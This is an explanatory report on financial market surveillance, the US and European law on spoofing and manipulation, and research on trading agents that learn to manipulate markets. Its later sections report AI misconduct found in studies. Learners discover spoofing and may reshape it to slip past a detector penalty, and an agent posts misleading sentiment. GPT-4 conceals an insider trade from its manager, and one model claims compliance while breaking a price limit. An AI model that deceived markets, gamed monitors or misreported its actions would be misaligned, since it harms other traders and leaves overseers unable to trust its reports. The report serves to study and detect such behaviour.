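# What financial market surveillance teaches about detecting manipulation by autonomous agents

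## Order books, forms of manipulation and who watches for them

Market surveillance is the monitoring of orders and trades on financial markets to detect two separate offences. Market manipulation is deceiving other traders, and insider dealing is trading on confidential information. Brokers, exchanges and government regulators share the work. They built their methods to catch human traders, but since about 2010 many of the traders they watch have been computer programs, and some of those programs now learn their own strategies. Surveillance staff therefore have long experience with software that acts by itself and may mislead whoever it deals with, a problem that is now appearing outside finance.

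### How an order book works

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, as Gould, Porter and colleagues noted in *Limit Order Books* (2010). The book lists the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A buy order, or bid, commits its owner to buy up to a stated number of shares at no more than a stated price. A sell order, or offer, commits its owner to sell at no less than a stated price. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread.

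Suppose the highest bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.02. A trader in a hurry can buy for $10.02 by sending a market order, which trades immediately against orders waiting in the book. A patient trader can send a limit order to buy at $10.00 and join the queue, but that order may never trade.

A large order can use up all the shares on offer at the best price and move on to worse prices. In a snapshot of Microsoft's book in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010), an order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08 meets offers for only 1,700: 1,000 shares at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. The remaining 300 shares wait in the book as a bid. Exchanges usually rank waiting orders by price and then by time of arrival, which gives traders a reason to show their orders early. A trader can cancel an order at any moment before it trades.

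Orders wait in public view, so the book shows what traders want to do before they do it. If traders are bidding for 7,000 shares and offering only 1,000, the price is more likely to rise than to fall. Gould and colleagues cite several studies in which the volumes waiting at the best bid and offer helped to predict price changes, and some high-speed traders build their business on such forecasts. Traders with a large order to fill may therefore prefer to hide its size. Many exchanges let them do this with "iceberg" orders, which display only part of their true size, but do not let traders display demand that does not exist.

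### A spoof in numbers

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, so that others misread supply or demand. The invented example below follows the steps Byrd programmed into a trader on a simulated stock market in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022).

The book starts with bids for 300 shares at $10.00, 400 at $9.99 and 500 at $9.98, and offers of 300 shares at $10.02, 400 at $10.03 and 500 at $10.04. A trader owns 1,000 shares and wants to sell them. Without any manipulation, a market order would sell 300 at $10.00, 400 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.98, for $9,990 in all.

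The spoofer first enters bids for 6,000 shares, half at $9.99 and half at $9.98. These are just below the best bid, so somebody else's order would have to trade first. The book now shows bids for 7,200 shares and offers for only 1,200. Other traders expect the price to rise, so sellers raise their offers and buyers raise their bids. The spoofer keeps raising the false bids too, always staying a little below the genuine ones. Once there are genuine bids for 1,000 shares at $10.06, the spoofer sells to those bidders for $10,060 and cancels all the false bids. Prices then fall back to where they began.

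| | Before | With false bids in place | After cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best bid | $10.00 | $10.06 | $10.00 |
| Best offer | $10.02 | $10.08 | $10.02 |
| Proceeds from selling 1,000 shares at once | $9,990 | $10,060 | $9,990 |

The spoofer has made $70 more than an honest sale would have brought. Fees aside, that $70 came from the buyers, who paid $10,060 for shares that would now fetch $9,990. The spoofer also took a risk, because a big seller could have traded against the false bids and left the spoofer with up to 6,000 unwanted shares.

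Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days in a market with 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations of the share and ten fast traders who forecast prices from the order book. Spoofing hurt the fast traders, and larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit. The other traders did better than they had without a spoofer, presumably because the fast traders could no longer profit at their expense. Real markets have a more varied mix of traders, but spoofing should still hurt most those who rely on the false signal.

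Cancelling orders is not suspicious in itself. *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024) examined four weeks of order data and found that traders had cancelled about 99.9% of their limit orders. Traders cancel orders that go stale when prices move, and trading programs also send and withdraw orders to probe for hidden ones. Detecting spoofing therefore requires examining the sequence (large orders on one side, a trade on the other, then the cancellation) and the intention behind it, which largely determines whether it is illegal.

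### Other false signals

An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists manipulative practices and treats spoofing and layering as a single practice. Layering is spoofing with several false orders stacked at successive prices, which makes a whole side of the book look thick. The false bids at $9.99 and $9.98 above were a small example. In real markets the orders often arrive within milliseconds of one another, according to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025).

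In wash trading, a trader fakes activity by deliberately buying from itself (a self-match), so the public record shows a trade although nobody's holdings or risks have changed. The Commission's description also covers colluding parties who pass a position back and forth. Marking the close means buying or selling at the end of a session to push the closing price up or down. Parties to other contracts use that price to work out what they owe each other.

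In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys an asset, promotes it to raise its price and sells to the people who were persuaded. Much of the deception happens in words, outside the order book. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes a current version in which fraudsters invite victims into "investment clubs" on social media and tell them when to buy a small company's shares and at what price. Some also break into strangers' brokerage accounts, sell the investments there and spend the proceeds on the promoted shares.

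Cross-market manipulation means moving the price in one market to profit from a position in another. For instance, a trader might sell shares at a loss to push their price below the level at which a much larger options contract pays out.

In all these schemes the manipulator plants a false signal about demand, activity or value, and profits when others act on it. The signal can take almost any form, and the Commission's catalogue includes moving an empty cargo ship, which might give a false impression of the supply of a commodity. A few of its entries fit the pattern less well because they can work without deceiving anyone. In an "abusive squeeze" a dominant holder exploits control over supply, and "quote stuffing" can slow competitors down with a flood of orders.

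The manipulator also chooses the timescale of the manipulation. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) amend the catalogue to let authorities assess its indicators over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, and single out algorithmic trading as a case where this matters.

### From the broker to the courtroom

Catching manipulators takes a chain of organisations, because each of them sees a different part of what happened.

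Brokers are the first to watch for manipulation, because most investors cannot send orders to an exchange directly. They go through a broker, who knows the customer's name and can refuse the order. FINRA requires American brokers to have a process reasonably designed to identify manipulative trades, and to promptly investigate any trade it identifies. In practice, a detector, which is a rule or model applied to the trading record afterwards, raises an alert, and an employee decides whether it deserves attention. FINRA's examiners found thresholds set too high or too low to catch anything meaningful, reviews that missed patterns running over several days or across several customers, and alerts that staff had reviewed late or without recording their conclusions.

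An exchange knows less about each customer than a broker does, but its order book holds orders from every broker's clients. Its alerts can therefore detect coordinated trading between two accounts at different brokers, though the exchange may not know who ultimately controls either account.

British firms that suspect market abuse must file a suspicious transaction and order report with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Such reports are one of the main triggers for insider-dealing investigations, according to Hickman & Rose's *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026). The FCA received 3,806 of them in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679, or 18%, concerned manipulation. Firms and trading venues can also send a "market observation" about activity in which neither they nor their clients took a direct part, even if they do not know who was behind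 it. The FCA received 302 of these in 2025, and 191, or 63%, concerned manipulation. The higher share is what one would expect if bystanders can see signs of manipulation without being able to identify who is responsible, though the numbers are small and reporting habits may explain part of the difference.

Regulators can identify the account holder, and they have the power to demand records from brokers and exchanges and compare them. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring civil cases, while the Justice Department handles criminal charges. The surveillance bodies stay involved after a case reaches prosecutors. When a jury convicted an activist short seller over a $21 million manipulation scheme, for example, the Justice Department (2026) thanked FINRA's Criminal Prosecution Assistance Group for its help.

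In June 2026 the SEC (2026) charged Mingran Wang, a Californian trader, with using spoofing to manipulate more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts from October 2021 to at least November 2024. These certificates let investors in the United States trade foreign companies' shares. Wang settled with the SEC and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the criminal case involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing and more than $1.3 million in proceeds. The maximum sentence is five years in prison (Appel, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*, 2026).

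Those totals average about $430 per spoof, so no single one would have looked significant. The charges came more than four and a half years after the first spoof. Punishment that late may deter other traders, but it doesn't help the people who bought at the false price. The only part of the system that acts sooner is the pre-trade gate, an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the market.

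### Three kinds of autonomous trader

Every trading program has an operator, the person or firm that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. How much the operator knows in advance about what the program will do depends on how the program chooses its actions.

The simplest kind follows fixed rules. Byrd's first spoofing program, for example, spoofed because Byrd had written the steps into its code, and anyone who read the code would have found them.

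A trading program that uses reinforcement learning finds its strategy by trial and error, guided by a reward such as profit. Byrd also built one of these, which could buy at once, bid slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its orders, refresh a bid, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed position, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. Spoofing was not one of its actions, but a program that can bid, sell and cancel can combine those actions to spoof. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes how a learning algorithm trying to sell may discover that placing buy orders first improves its price. The algorithm would do this without any understanding that the orders mislead others, and its operator may not realise it either.

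In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind AI chatbots) chooses the actions, which can include placing orders, sending messages to people and calling other software. Byrd's learner had six possible actions, while such an agent has an almost unlimited range. It could write the promotion for a pump-and-dump as well as place the trades, and words alone can move a market. The AFM recounts that in April 2025 an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 share index swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, before the White House denied the story.

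The AFM judged in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread, and that approval rules and governance designed by people still typically constrained it. Any agent that trades must also go through a broker and an exchange's access controls, like any other trader.

Away from exchanges, agents that send messages, use software tools and strike deals face no such requirement. Parts of the surveillance chain also depend on features peculiar to markets. An order has a price, size, direction and time, recorded in a fixed format. It comes from an account, and a broker can reject it. Afterwards, an investigator can use the market price to put the damage at $70. An agent that talks a supplier into a bad contract by email may leave behind only the emails, with no broker in between and no market price from which to calculate the loss.

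## How the law defines manipulation

American law defines market manipulation mainly by the trader's intent, while European law defines it mainly by the effect on other traders. Both definitions cover a person who plans a spoof like the $70 one above, but they can lead to different results when a program arrives at the same sequence of orders by itself.

### The American tests

The United States has several overlapping rules against manipulation. The most detailed apply to futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and to swaps, in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price or rate. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates both.

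Congress banned spoofing in these markets in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* (2024) defines it as making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before it trades. The order does not have to move the price or earn the trader money. The definition also does not mention misleading anyone, so it is broader than the ordinary meaning of spoofing. In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the CFTC rejected trade groups' requests to require a manipulative purpose. It also confirmed that a single instance can break the law but that recklessness is not enough.

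Congress required intent for spoofing but set weaker standards for two other practices banned in the same subsection. Traders break the law if they intentionally or recklessly disregard orderly trading at the close of a session. The ban on "violating" a bid or offer, for instance by buying above the lowest price on offer, does not mention the trader's state of mind.

An older prohibition makes it a felony to manipulate the price of a commodity, future or swap. No statute defines "manipulate", as the law firm Steptoe points out, so the CFTC and the courts developed a test with four parts:

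- The trader was able to influence market prices.
- An artificial price existed.
- The trader caused it.
- The trader specifically intended to cause it.

The second part is hard to prove. Courts call a price artificial if it does not reflect the basic forces of supply and demand, but they have no agreed way to measure this, according to Robins Kaplan's *Defining market manipulation*. The artificial part of the price in the invented spoof above was plainly six cents, but it would be harder to isolate in a real market, where news and other people's orders would have moved the price at the same time.

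Recklessness does not satisfy the fourth part, according to an analysis on the legal database vLex. Someone who tries to manipulate a price and fails can still be liable, and the authorities then need not show an artificial price. They must still show intent and an act that furthers it, according to the *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019) from FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the CFTC a broader anti-fraud power. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) used that power to create Rule 180.1, modelled on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. Rule 180.1 covers deceptive schemes that a trader carries out intentionally or recklessly, whether or not they produce an artificial price. The government does not have to show that anyone relied on the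 deception or lost money. Recklessness here means carelessness so extreme that the trader must almost certainly have realised what was happening, so the rule does not cover honest mistakes or ordinary negligence.

The 2010 spoofing ban does not cover shares, so for those the authorities rely on broader provisions against fraud and manipulation, including Rule 10b-5. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* states that spoofing cases always require proof of an intent to cancel orders, so proving recklessness may help the authorities less than the general rule suggests.

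### The European test

Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024) applies a single definition of manipulation to shares, derivatives and other financial instruments. It includes any trade, order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that fixes, or is likely to fix, a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Because a likely effect is enough, a regulator does not have to show that any trader was misled.

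Neither part of this definition mentions what the trader intended or knew. The omission looks deliberate, because another paragraph of Article 12 makes a person who spreads false information about a financial instrument liable only if they "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading. On this wording, an operator could be liable for a program's misleading order even if it had no way of foreseeing the order, but would be liable for the same program's misleading social media post only if it knew or should have known that the post was misleading. American law on false market reports is more lenient than the European rule on false information, since it requires knowledge or recklessness and exempts some good-faith mistakes.

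A separate passage deals with order placement, including cancellations and changes, and names algorithmic and high-frequency trading. Such activity is manipulation if it has one of the effects that Article 12 prohibits and works in any of these ways:

- It disrupts or delays the exchange's trading system.
- It makes genuine orders harder for others to identify.
- It creates a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, particularly by starting or worsening a trend.

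Again, the activity only has to be likely to do one of these things. The first two cover a program that floods an exchange with orders, even if no single order looks misleading.

The regulation also lists indicators for firms and regulators to consider, none of which proves manipulation by itself. Seven concern false signals and artificial prices, and two concern other kinds of deception. The most relevant to spoofing is how far a trader's orders change the visible order book before the trader removes them. Others include trades that don't change the real owner, and bursts of activity that move a price which then reverses.

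The European Commission's longer catalogue of practices links the indicators to recognisable schemes. For example, it lists a high ratio of cancelled orders as a possible sign of "momentum ignition", in which a trader starts a price trend and profits when others join it. Amendments to the catalogue took effect on 5 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). Under the amendments, a trader's unfilled orders can count towards the size of its position, a suspicious price reversal can be partial, and an unusual change in trading volume can matter as well as a change in price.

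The catalogue does refer to intent when it describes spoofing as placing large orders "in order to" trade on the other side of the book, with "no intention" that the large orders should trade. But such descriptions are illustrations, and the definition in Article 12 does not depend on them.

A trader accused of giving false signals or fixing a price has a defence if they can prove that their reasons were legitimate and that their behaviour followed an accepted market practice. A practice is accepted only if a national regulator has approved it after considering matters such as its transparency and its effect on liquidity, which is the ease of trading without moving the price. The regulator must notify the EU's securities authority at least three months before the practice takes effect, and review it at least every two years. Approval in one market does not apply in another.

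A trader with a good reason but no approved practice therefore cannot use the defence and has to argue that the signal was not misleading. This applies to many market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. The regulation explicitly protects market makers in its rules on insider dealing, but not in its rules on manipulation.

In the United States, whoever brings a manipulation case must prove it. While the CFTC was drafting Rule 180.1, Senator Carl Levin urged it to make traders prove that their conduct was not manipulative, but the final rule did not shift the burden.

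### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation in its own law after leaving the bloc, so Article 12 applies there with the same test. There are two main differences. The FCA replaces the EU's national authorities in the British text of the indicators (Better Regulation's *Annex I*), and the British catalogue of practices (Better Regulation's *Annex II, Section 1*) dates from 31 December 2020 and lacks the EU's 2026 additions. The practical gap is probably small because the indicators are not exhaustive in either version, so the FCA can still consider a partial price reversal.

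### One program under every test

Suppose a firm uses a learning algorithm to trade, with profit as its only goal. In a month the algorithm places 10,000 orders and cancels 9,500. It repeatedly enters large bids, waits for the price to rise, sells shares it already holds and cancels the bids. The price then falls back. Nobody at the firm designed this pattern, asked for it or noticed it.

The 95% figure is very weak evidence of manipulation, because traders in the order data described earlier cancelled about 99.9% of their limit orders. The repeated sequence of bids, sales and cancellations is what makes the program suspicious.

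The American spoofing ban probably does not apply. It requires an intent to cancel an order at the moment of placing it, and no person at the firm had that intent. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* describes a case in which an appeals court stressed this requirement. A price-manipulation charge would also fail. The program could move the price, and a regulator might show that it caused an artificial one, but nobody specifically intended this. A charge of attempted manipulation would fail too, because an attempt also requires intent.

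Under the fraud-based rules, the firm's liability depends on how it behaved. If its staff had dismissed months of alerts about the program cancelling large bids after each sale, a regulator could argue that they were reckless. If they had tested the program properly, monitored it and still missed the pattern, they were at most negligent, which the rules do not cover. Even with evidence of recklessness, a court might want proof that somebody intended the cancellations.

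Under Article 12, the firm has probably manipulated the market. The bids made demand look stronger than it was, and they disappeared before they could trade. The regulator would not need to show that anyone planned this or that the firm profited. It is also very unlikely that a regulator had approved the pattern as an accepted practice. The AFM holds that firms are fully accountable for the behaviour of their self-learning models.

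Whether any individual would be liable is less clear. When the trader is a company, the European Union's regulation also applies to people who "participate in the decision" to carry out the activity, subject to national law. Somebody decided to switch the program on, without anyone deciding that it should place misleading bids.

| Test | Required state of mind | Must the price be artificial? | Likely result for the program |
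|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Intent to cancel before execution | No | No violation |
| US price manipulation | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | Yes, unless the charge is attempt | No violation |
| US fraud-based rules | Intent or recklessness | No | Depends on what the firm ignored |
| EU and UK Article 12, false signals | None stated | No | Violation |

Now suppose the program is an honest market maker. It also cancels 95% of its orders and makes money as prices move, but it cancels because its quotes have gone stale, and it is willing to trade at any price it displays. It would not count as manipulative under any of the American tests. It should also pass the European test, because its orders accurately show what it will do. The firm might still have to explain itself, because some of its orders will disappear shortly before a price change by coincidence.

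### What each kind of test costs

The buyers in the earlier example lose $70 whether or not anyone planned the spoof. Under an intent test, nobody is punished for that loss if a learning algorithm came up with the spoof. The test also gives operators a reason not to examine their programs closely, because a firm that discovers the pattern can no longer say that nobody knew. A recklessness standard reduces this incentive because it covers firms that ignore obvious warnings, but it does not cover firms whose monitoring is merely poor.

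Intent tests can also be too broad. In complaints to the CFTC, trade groups said that traders sometimes enter larger orders than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the rest once they have enough. These traders may well expect from the start to cancel part of the order. The agency answered that cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful, which protects them but makes each case depend on motive.

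The advantage of an intent test is that it gives traders fair warning. Traders generally know whether they mean to cancel an order, but they cannot always know how others will interpret it. This matters because a knowing violation of the spoofing ban can bring up to ten years in prison.

A test based on effects covers spoofing that nobody planned, but it makes a trader's liability depend partly on other traders' software. In Byrd's simulation, false bids hurt only the fast traders who forecast prices from the order book. The same bids would mislead nobody in a market without such traders. A market maker cannot see how its competitors' programs work, so it cannot be certain how they will respond to its orders.

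Cautious market makers may respond by quoting fewer shares or a wider spread. If the spread grows from two cents to four, someone who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them pays $20 more. Honest investors would bear that cost on every such trade, even though the great majority involve no manipulation.

An effects test also needs a way to decide when an order is false. A human spoofer's order is usually considered false because the trader never meant it to trade, which brings intent back in. With a program, a regulator could instead check whether it consistently withdraws its large orders just as they become likely to trade while leaving its small ones in place. A market maker's cancellations, by contrast, should follow changes in the asset's value more closely than the chance that an order will trade.

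Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, argues for a definition centred on harm, because learning traders may manipulate markets regardless of any specific human intent. A middle course would be to extend the "ought to have known" test in the EU's rule on false information to orders. The firm in the example would then be liable only if reasonable monitoring would have revealed the pattern. Courts would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable for a program whose strategy can change after every round of training.

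## Trading agents that learn to manipulate without being told to

The program in the last example began to spoof although nobody had designed or told it to. Researchers have seen trading programs do the same in simulated markets when profit was their only goal. The evidence is weaker for language-model agents, because in many of the tests where one misbehaved, its instructions or another trader had already suggested the idea.

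### From a profit reward to a spoof

A common way to build a learning trader is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate of how much money each action will bring in each situation, and adjusts the estimate after every result. For action a in situation s, the estimate is, on average:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and V(s′) is the program's estimate of what it will earn from then on. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so money earned later counts a little less.

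Suppose a learner paid $9,950 for 1,000 of the shares in the earlier spoofing example. If it sells at once, it receives $9,990, a reward of $40. At first it acts mostly at random, so it eventually places large bids before selling. The bids earn nothing directly, but other traders take them for real demand, so the price rises and the sale brings in $10,060, a reward of $110. If γ is 0.95, the estimate for placing bids moves towards 0.95 × $110, or $104.50, while the estimate for selling at once stays at $40. The learner therefore places bids more often.

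The agent learns to cancel in the same way. When it leaves its bids in the book after selling, some of them trade as the price falls back, leaving it with shares worth less than it paid.

A trading agent can learn to manipulate without being told to only if it can place and cancel orders, other traders react to its unfilled orders, and its reward includes the profit from their reaction. Many ordinary trading programs meet these conditions. The agent's calculation does not include whether an order is honest.

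*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) makes an early version of the argument. It represents a trader building up a holding of two futures contracts as a piece moving across a small grid. One square was blocked because too few people were trading, and a spoof could shift the blockage. From one position, a spoofer needed two moves to reach the target, while an honest trader needed four. When spoofing cost no more than honest trading, it was among the best moves in most positions. Making the spoof fail nine times in ten did not remove it from the best moves, but a fine that raised its cost from 1 to about 4.5 did.

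Martínez-Miranda and colleagues calculated the best moves from the full rules of the grid, using a layout in which manipulation could be profitable. Their result explains the incentive to manipulate, but it doesn't show whether a program would discover spoofing on its own in a market full of other traders.

### Byrd's two learners

Byrd tested this in the simulated market described earlier, with its 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones. He first needed a way to recognise spoofing, so he ran his hand-written spoofer in the market, recorded every order and cancellation, and cut each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. This produced about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. He then trained a neural network to score each sequence from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that looked more like spoofing.

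The network needed only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its side (buy or sell). Adding prices and sizes did not make it more accurate. On roughly 520,000 test sequences, the final version raised 36 false alerts and missed one spoof. It would likely do far worse in a real market, because every example of spoofing came from variants of the same program.

Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with an agent that learned to trade. One version could only buy at the current price, sell, or do nothing, so it had no waiting bids to cancel. After ten simulated days of training, it averaged a profit of $405 a day, and its detector score was practically zero.

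The unrestricted version could also place and cancel waiting bids. It had the same reward and training, and nobody steered it towards spoofing. With bids of 2,500 shares, it made $61,764 a day, about 150 times as much as the restricted version. Its profit depended heavily on the size of the bids, ranging from $23,644 with 750 shares to $120,997 with 1,500. Its detector score averaged 0.755 over all sizes, close to the 0.842 of a program with fixed spoofing rules. It also had occasional catastrophic losses, probably on days when its false bids traded.

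The comparison does not isolate the effect of cancelling, because the restricted learner could not place waiting bids at all. Some of the extra profit could in principle have come from using such bids honestly. But the detector score was high and the money came mainly from the fast traders who read the order book, and both facts point to spoofing.

### Paying the learner less for spoofing

Byrd next used the detector during training, to discourage the behaviour. In one version he reduced the reward for each profitable sale according to the score of the learner's last 20 actions:

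r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

Here r is the original reward, Θ is the detector's score and r′ is the reward the learner receives. In the invented example, a spoofed sale with a profit of $110 and a score of 0.9 would earn the learner a reward of only $11. An honest sale with a profit of $40 and a score of 0 would still earn $40, so the learner would now get a larger reward from the honest sale.

The other version kept the same rewards but changed how the learner chose its next action. Before each choice, the program added each possible action in turn to the learner's recent history and used the detector to score the result. It then multiplied the action's estimated value by one minus that score, which made the learner less likely to choose suspicious actions.

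| Trading program | Mean daily profit | Detector score | Mean daily loss per fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Learner without waiting bids | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Learner with re-ranked actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

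The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, which did better than the other nine. Both penalised learners earned about a third of the unrestricted learner's profit and avoided its catastrophic losses.

The penalties almost eliminated high detector scores, which is how Byrd defines spoofing in this experiment. A low score means only that the learner's actions no longer resembled those of the hand-written spoofer. The last column shows that the fast traders still lost nearly 50 times as much with a penalised learner in the market as with the restricted one. Perhaps the learners were placing bids they were willing to trade, and the fast traders misread them. Or the learners may have found another way to mislead the same traders, one that the detector had never seen. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

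A better detector would not remove this difficulty. A learner can raise its reward under this formula by giving up the spoof or by altering it until the detector's score drops, and it will learn whichever is more profitable. Byrd acknowledges that the method only inhibits behaviour the detector recognises, and suggests that firms use several detectors together. That would leave fewer gaps, but a learner would still be rewarded for finding one.

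### A learner that can post on social media

A learning agent with access to a language model can also send false signals in words. Byrd studied this possibility in two 2025 papers, the preprint *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* and the conference paper *The Accidental Pump and Dump*. The figures below come from the preprint, which describes the experiment in detail.

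About every 30 seconds, the learner chose how many shares to buy or sell and set the tone of a post on a scale from −1 to 1. The software turned that number into a phrase such as "extremely negative", and a small language model, Llama 3.2, wrote a post about the share in that tone. About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of recent posts, used another model to judge whether they were positive or negative, and bought or sold accordingly. Both traded in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund.

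The learner's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. It had no information about what the second number did. When its posts reached the other trader, its average profit was 50% higher than when it could only trade, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. The other trader's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the learner had discovered how to influence the other trader through the mood of its posts.

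The evidence for this is weaker than for spoofing. Averaged over the nine securities, the learner's daily profit rose by about $270, from $533 to $803, while the other trader lost only about $2.50 more. Most of the extra money must therefore have come from the replayed orders, which belonged to past traders who could not react. For most of the securities, results also varied by well over $1,000 between trials, so with 180 trials in each condition, chance could explain much of the difference. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data the learner had trained on, so they do not show whether the tactic would work on a new day.

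Even so, the experiment shows how an operator could end up with a program that manipulates through words. The language model wrote enthusiastic posts because the software prompted it to, and the learner selected whatever mood had been profitable in the past. Neither component was instructed to deceive anyone, yet one post accused other traders of running a pump-and-dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had never happened.

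### Language models with ordinary trading tasks

The language-model agents in the tests below were trained on a great deal of text about markets, presumably including descriptions of spoofing, but not on trading profits. A test of whether they would use such tactics unprompted has to give them a legitimate task in a market where their orders can affect the price.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) did this with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agents either had to buy 40 lots cheaply or act as market makers. In some sessions the simulator moved prices in response to displayed orders, so a spoof could have helped. Over 1,680 sessions, the detectors for spoofing and layering raised no alerts. The only alerts were for self-matches, in which a market-making agent's new order traded with one of its own waiting orders. Sonnet self-matched in 10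 of the 30 market-making sessions that had neither a pre-trade gate to block self-matches nor a reminder about conduct. The self-matches look like clumsy quoting rather than deliberate wash trading.

This is a real null result, but the agents had little opportunity to discover manipulation. Each session lasted 12 minutes, with one decision a minute, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. A search program also later found spoof-like sequences that the detectors missed. Letting an agent trade for weeks and keep notes on what had worked would be a much harder test.

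*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but its design ruled out manipulation because prices followed a fixed path whatever the agents did. It counted orders that broke rules, such as a limit on daily price moves or a ban on reselling shares bought the same day. These made up 8.0% of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 11.8% from the Chinese model Kimi K3. Some of these orders broke limits that the models lacked the information to check.

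All three had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect. In one case an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted that a price had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% limit, then submitted a sale at that price and stated that it complied with the rules. An agent can evidently break a rule it has just described without any plan to deceive. Profit-seeking can also do damage without breaking rules. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets and found that agents that raised their own profits could make prices more volatile.

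Misconduct is easier to produce when somebody else proposes it. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B play a Deutsche Bank silver trader in a simulation based on transcripts from a real lawsuit over silver prices. An agent playing the rival bank UBS asked Gemma for help moving the price. When the requests were worded neutrally, Gemma traded in the requested direction after 3 of 60. When the UBS agent added blame, for example by saying that both banks were losing money and that it needed Gemma to change that, Gemma did so after 20 of 60.

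The score counts only the direction of the trade, so some of these trades may have been coincidence. In separate runs, however, pressure from Gemma's own managers increased its trading volume at least tenfold without making it more likely to go along with UBS, so a general increase in trading is unlikely to explain the effect of blame. The experiment suggests that a manipulator could recruit somebody else's agent through wording alone, though it does not show that Gemma would have thought of the scheme itself.

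Other researchers write the manipulation into the agent's instructions. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, for instance, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) built a ten-agent exchange and prompted one agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter and plan its exit. They say they did not test whether a model would invent the tactic. A model may also refuse a direct request to manipulate. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design order sequences that would profit from false orders and evade the detectors, it refused in all 240 rounds.

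A 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues is harder to classify. They told GPT-4 to act as an investment manager, put it under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. It traded on the tip and concealed this from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that because the experiment supplied the role and the objective, the behaviour does not show that the model formed an intent to deceive on its own. It also notes that changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade.

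The objection matters less for surveillance than for claims about the model's goals, because real operators also give their agents roles, profit targets and bad news about performance. But the experiment concerned insider dealing and concealment, so it offers no direct evidence that a language model would mislead a market through its orders.

These tests also leave out repeated training on profit, which produced spoofing in Byrd's learners. A firm that trained a language model on its trading results would combine that incentive with a much larger action space.

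### Are simulated markets too easy to move?

A learner can discover spoofing only if false orders move the price, and in a simulation the researcher decides how other traders respond to those orders. Byrd's fast traders kept relying on the order book no matter how much money they lost. When the unrestricted learner was present, the ten of them lost a combined average of about $7 million a day. The learner received less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the ordinary traders. Real firms would have changed their programs or switched them off long before the learner finished training.

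Costs matter too, because spoofing requires many messages and at least one trade. Byrd charged his spoofing learner a small fee for each message, but his posting learner paid no fixed costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies that tested trading agents reported explicit transaction costs.

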